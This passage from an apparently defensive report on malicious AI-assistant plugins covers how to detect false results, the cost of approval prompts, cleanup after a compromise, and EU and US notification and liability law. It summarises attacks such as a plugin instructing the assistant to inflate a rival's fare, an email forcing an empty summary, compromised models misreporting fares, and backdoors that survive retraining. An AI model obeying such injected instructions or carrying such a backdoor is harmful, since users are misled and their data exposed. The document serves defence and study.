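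All of these defences would let the flight plugin hide a cheaper airline, because a false list of fares sends no private data anywhere. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email tricks the second model into writing an empty summary, which FIDES would pass on. Their count of successful attacks leaves out those that only changed text.

#### Comparison with a second source

The most direct defence against a plugin that returns false or incomplete results is to query a second one. If one flight plugin omits a cheaper airline, the user can still find it when the second plugin lists it. If the two show different fares for the same flight, the user knows to check with the airline.

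Comparing answers from different plugins works only if the assistant keeps the plugins separate. Wu, Roesner and colleagues built two ride-hailing plugins, one of which contained an instruction to add $10 to the other's fare. An ordinary assistant followed the instruction, which made the comparison worthless. Their system, IsolateGPT, ran each plugin separately and reported both fares unchanged. The malicious plugin could still have reported a false fare for its own service, and two plugins that share a data source can repeat the same error.

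In the study by Yang, Song and colleagues described earlier, telling models to verify results helped, but that doesn't show how much an honest second source would help.

#### Displaying the tool's own result

A compromised model or router can misreport the accurate fares a flight plugin returns. The host can expose this by displaying the plugin's list next to the model's answer, without passing the list through the model. A user who is told that the 9:40 flight is cheapest could then see a cheaper one at 7:15. The display doesn't help if the plugin returns false fares.

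The closest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose participants approved fewer harmful requests when they saw the exact arguments and a full log. Those participants were judging actions and knew from the prompt that they had to make a decision. Someone reading an answer about flights has less reason to open a table of raw data. Few participants in Li, Dai and colleagues' study of compromised assistants noticed an attack, so a display that users must choose to read would probably help only a minority.

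#### Checks against curated knowledge

A program can also compare the answer with a database that experts maintain. The medical checker by Oermann's team, described earlier, did well in a simulation. This method suits facts that change slowly, such as which drugs are dangerous together or whether an airline refunds cancelled tickets, but is much less useful for today's fares. The host should run the comparison itself, since a compromised model could misreport the result.

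The database can also be wrong. In an example from *Agenra*, a compromised directory returns a false address. The monitor follows its rule correctly and approves the message, which goes to the wrong person.

### The cost in convenience

People use an integrated assistant to avoid doing each step themselves, so they may switch off a defence that keeps interrupting them or keeps their plugins apart. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports this concern. User review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about assistants that work on users' files, and in 80 of those the assistant was running with automatic approval. Some users had accepted that risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

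Labels can reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes by up to 30% compared with an assistant that never has to ask permission. Kolluri and colleagues reply to critics that this is the wrong comparison, because many real products ask before every consequential action. With labels, the host needs to ask only when it can't establish that an action follows the rules.

On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, an assistant that asked for approval every time needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model is given the rules and plans around them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the assistant that always asked.

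Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of a single action. If an email lists ten chores, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. That one decision then matters more, because if the email contains a hidden instruction, the assistant will trust that too.

Automated review is another way to interrupt people less. In Yan's study, a third group had a model review each action, and the model blocked only about 6 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than the people who approved every action themselves. A host that uses this method should run the reviewing model separately, because a compromised model can't be trusted to review its own calls.

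These replies are convincing if the assistant's plugins are trustworthy, as Kolluri and colleagues assumed. They also counted approvals when nobody was attacking, and assumed that users would catch any attack that reached them. If the host treated every outside developer's tool description as untrusted, the assistant would start each conversation in an untrusted state and would probably have to ask users for approval far more often.

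For now, following Willison's advice may be easier than using any of these systems. The user can keep the flight plugin in an assistant with no access to email or memory, and type in the two dates from Priya's email.

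## After a compromise: removal, notification and legal duties

A user who discovers that the flight plugin was malicious will probably uninstall it first. But the attacker may still have the passport number and access to the mailbox, and a false note may remain in the assistant's memory. Somebody also has to remove the plugin from the registry, warn the other people who installed it, and tell Priya that a stranger has read her email. Different parties control these steps, and the law doesn't always require anyone to take them.

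### Removing the plugin

Registries can act quickly once they receive a report. In the skills.sh campaign, Vercel and GitHub removed the fake skills within 12 hours, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. By then the skills had been malicious for three weeks. The attacker had also put two malicious packages on PyPI, where researchers spotted each within two hours. More people probably watch new uploads to PyPI, which is much older than any skill registry.

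Removal is often incomplete. Snyk, a security company, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in skills, and eight of the skills were still on ClawHub when Snyk published its findings. Trend Micro found 39 other malicious skills that ClawHub had taken down, but their code was still in ClawHub's GitHub repository and the skills were available on other sites.

TechRadar points out that taking down a listing leaves installed copies in place, so users have to delete those copies themselves. A plugin that runs through a central platform is easier to stop. In August 2025 attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot made by Salesloft that companies connect to their customer records. On 28 August Salesforce, which stores such records, blocked Drift from connecting to its platform, Krebs on Security (2025) reports. The makers of assistants could block skills in a similar way by having the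 host check a list of banned ones each time it starts.

A list like this would work less well for downloaded models. Hugging Face can delete a malicious model from its site, but the copies on people's computers keep working, even offline. Some users will have retrained or compressed their copy and uploaded it under another name. Retraining or compressing a model changes its hash, so a list of banned hashes would miss the new version, although the backdoor may still be there. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can replace it for everyone at once.

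### Ending the attacker's access

Zenity Labs advises treating a computer as compromised if the malicious code ran on it, and replacing every credential the code could have reached if nobody can rule out that it ran. This can be a lot of work because, on a Mac or Linux machine, the program in the skills.sh campaign looked in 127 places for keys to cloud services, databases and code repositories. The attacker's instructions also deleted the downloaded program after it ran, so its absence is weak evidence that it never ran. A record of connections to the attacker's address is better evidence of whether it did.

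Changing the password may not lock the attacker out. When someone logs in, the website gives their browser a session token that keeps them logged in. An attacker who copies the token can use the account until the token expires or the website cancels it, and some websites don't cancel it when the password changes. Oleg Zaytsev, a researcher at Island quoted by Help Net Security, therefore advises isolating the computer and revoking active sessions, access keys and any permission that lets one service act in another. Isolation should come first, because malware that is still running could steal the new passwords too.

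Unit 42 notes that a malicious skill can act through the assistant's own logins, so these need the same treatment. In the Drift case, Google learned that the attackers had also read email in a few company accounts. It then told customers to invalidate every token stored in or connected to Drift, whichever service it was for.

None of this recovers stolen data. The user can replace the passport, but the attacker still knows the name of the user's child and what Priya wrote about her client.

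### Correcting false answers

A company can replace a leaked password without knowing who saw it, but to correct a false fare it has to know who received the answer and what the true fare was at the time. This requires a log of the plugin's results and the assistant's replies, and the host may have kept neither. Even with a complete log, the old fares may no longer be available for comparison.

If the model was compromised, investigators could run the logged questions through a clean model and compare the answers. But even two clean models answer many questions differently, so someone would have to review the differences and could find it hard to tell a planted falsehood from an ordinary mistake.

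People may already have acted on the answers. The traveller has paid for the 9:40, and a refund depends on the airline. The building manager who received the wrong list of doors can get a correct one, but it won't show who has entered the room in the meantime. Developers may have copied insecure code into several programs before anyone finds it.

False entries in memory are easy to delete if the user can recognise them. A host that recorded where each entry came from could remove everything a malicious plugin had added. Without that record, the safest course is to delete everything saved since the plugin was installed, including notes the user wanted to keep.

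### Notification under EU law

#### Personal data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Under Article 33, the controller must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected. A company that processes data for a controller must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay.

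If Priya's colleague used the travel assistant for work, their employer would probably have to report the theft. If they used it privately, the GDPR would not apply to them, because it exempts purely personal activities. The assistant's provider might also have duties, but it may not know about the theft. An employer that keeps no logs may never find out either, or may be unable to tell whose data the attacker took. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the employer becomes aware of the breach.

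These rules may soon become looser. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announcement. The Council wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk is high, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Authorities might then hear nothing about a plugin that collected only travel dates and hotel names. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EU's data protection bodies supported both changes in February. But negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. As of December 2026, the limit is still 72 hours.

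The GDPR rarely helps with false answers, since information such as an airfare isn't personal data. It does count the unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, which could include a false preference saved to the assistant's memory of the user.

#### Exploited flaws and severe incidents

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not an incident involves personal data. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws in their products that malicious actors have exploited and incidents that severely affect the products' security, as ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

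ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reporting platform. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, while the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users.

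A researcher's demonstration doesn't count as exploitation, so AIR's tests of Plugin4Shell would not have triggered a report on their own. The tampered version of Claude Code's extension that appeared on Open VSX in late October comes closer to requiring one. The Act treats an incident as severe if it can lead to malicious code running on a user's system, and the extension gave the attacker a hidden connection to users' computers.

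The Act covers little of what happens in the skill registries. A criminal who publishes a malicious skill won't report it, and a hobbyist who gives away a skill is generally not a manufacturer under the Act. Open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, have no reporting duty until 11 December 2027. Under one of the Act's recitals, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as placing it on the market, so most registries probably fall outside these duties too. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. A registry that knowingly leaves malware online can lose its protection from liability.

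#### Poisoned data and models

Article 15 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning attacks on training data or pretrained components. The requirement covers only high-risk AI systems and isn't in force yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment. For AI in products such as medical devices, it applies from August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

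An assistant that ranks job applicants would therefore have to meet the requirement eventually, but the travel assistant probably never would have to. Article 15 covers how developers build a system, and doesn't require them to notify people who received false answers.

Article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them against attack and report serious incidents. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in both articles. Neither article would do much about a small backdoored model uploaded to a public hub.

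| Who | Main duties in the EU, December 2026 | What can fall through |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin publisher | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents, and inform users, if it is a manufacturer | Free plugins by hobbyists; criminals |
| Registry | Accept reports of illegal content and act on them | Warning people who have already installed the plugin |
| Model supplier | Protect the most powerful models and report serious incidents | Small or altered models |
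| Assistant provider | Same as a plugin publisher for software it sells; GDPR duties for personal data it handles | Thefts it cannot see; false answers |
| Organisation using the assistant | Report personal data breaches within 72 hours, and tell people at high risk | Breaches it never detects; false answers |

### Notification in the United States

The US has no general federal law on breach notification, but every state has its own. These laws usually cover specific kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security or bank account number. A stolen passport number would count in some states, but Priya's complaint about her client generally would not. Deadlines also vary. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify people within 30 days.

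Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed on 31 March 2026 that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. On 9 April *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a law firm's notice, alleged that Mercor had not reported the breach to state attorneys general. The firm was looking for clients to sue Mercor, so its allegation is weak evidence that Mercor broke the law.

### Lawsuits and liability

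Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the claims, calling them speculative. The suits allege negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of an implied contract, among other claims, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

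One suit, described by Bloomberg Law, also accuses LiteLLM and another vendor, Delve AI, of negligence. The job applicants who brought it had given their data to Mercor and may never have heard of LiteLLM. The court may have to decide whether LiteLLM owed them a duty of care, and how much it matters that LiteLLM was also a victim of the attack.

A recent ruling unrelated to AI suggests how such a claim could succeed. On 8 October 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let students continue most of their case against Fireworks Software, which had held their data for a college. According to the National Law Review's *Student Data, Vendor Duties, and a Case That Moves Forward*, the judge found it plausible that the company owed the students reasonable care, even though they had given their data to the college. The students also complain that they were notified late of the breach. The argument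 would fit a plugin developer that stores users' email on its own servers. Whether it would fit LiteLLM is less clear, because LiteLLM's software ran on its customers' machines.

A proposed class action over the Drift attack named Salesloft and AppFolio, another company involved, as defendants (Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*). A related set of cases concerns thefts from Salesforce's customers by attackers who tricked people into giving them access. At issue is whether Salesforce, as the platform, shares the blame. In December 2025 a judicial panel found that most of the complaints it reviewed did not mention Salesforce, according to Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025). A California judge has since combined 13 cases, and the court's page for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*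 lists a hearing on 29 October 2026 on Salesforce's request to dismiss them.

By early December there seemed to be no public judgment or regulator's fine that settled who is liable for a compromised AI plugin.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal files, but not purely financial losses, so the traveller couldn't use it to recover the extra cost of the 9:40. It also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business.

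### What official guidance adds

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's public guidance on malicious plugins for AI assistants covers preparation that these notification rules don't spell out. The Centre tells organisations to keep a list of every plugin, its version and what it connects to, and to decide in advance how to disable a plugin, replace its credentials and review the logs. It also tells them to ask, before using a marketplace, how quickly it removes malicious plugins and how it alerts users. These questions matter because a registry may have no legal duty to warn people who installed a malicious plugin, as the table above shows.

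In its list of the top ten risks for language model applications, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, also recommends keeping an inventory of components. An inventory would have helped companies find out quickly whether they used LiteLLM.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates both OWASP's guidance and that of NIST, the US standards institute, on attacks against AI as covering AI supply chains only partly. The comparison isn't neutral, because Cisco was promoting its own framework, which it rated as complete in all seven areas.

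NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework is more useful for dealing with false answers. It recommends that organisations plan for failures in other companies' AI systems and tell the people affected about errors as well as security incidents. An employer that followed this advice would tell its staff that the travel assistant had given them false fares, even if no data had leaked.

But the framework is voluntary, and someone who installed the plugin at home has no employer to do this for them. The registry may be unable to identify them, and the assistant's provider may not know what answers the plugin gave them. They might learn of the problem only from the news, and would then have to work out which of those answers were wrong.
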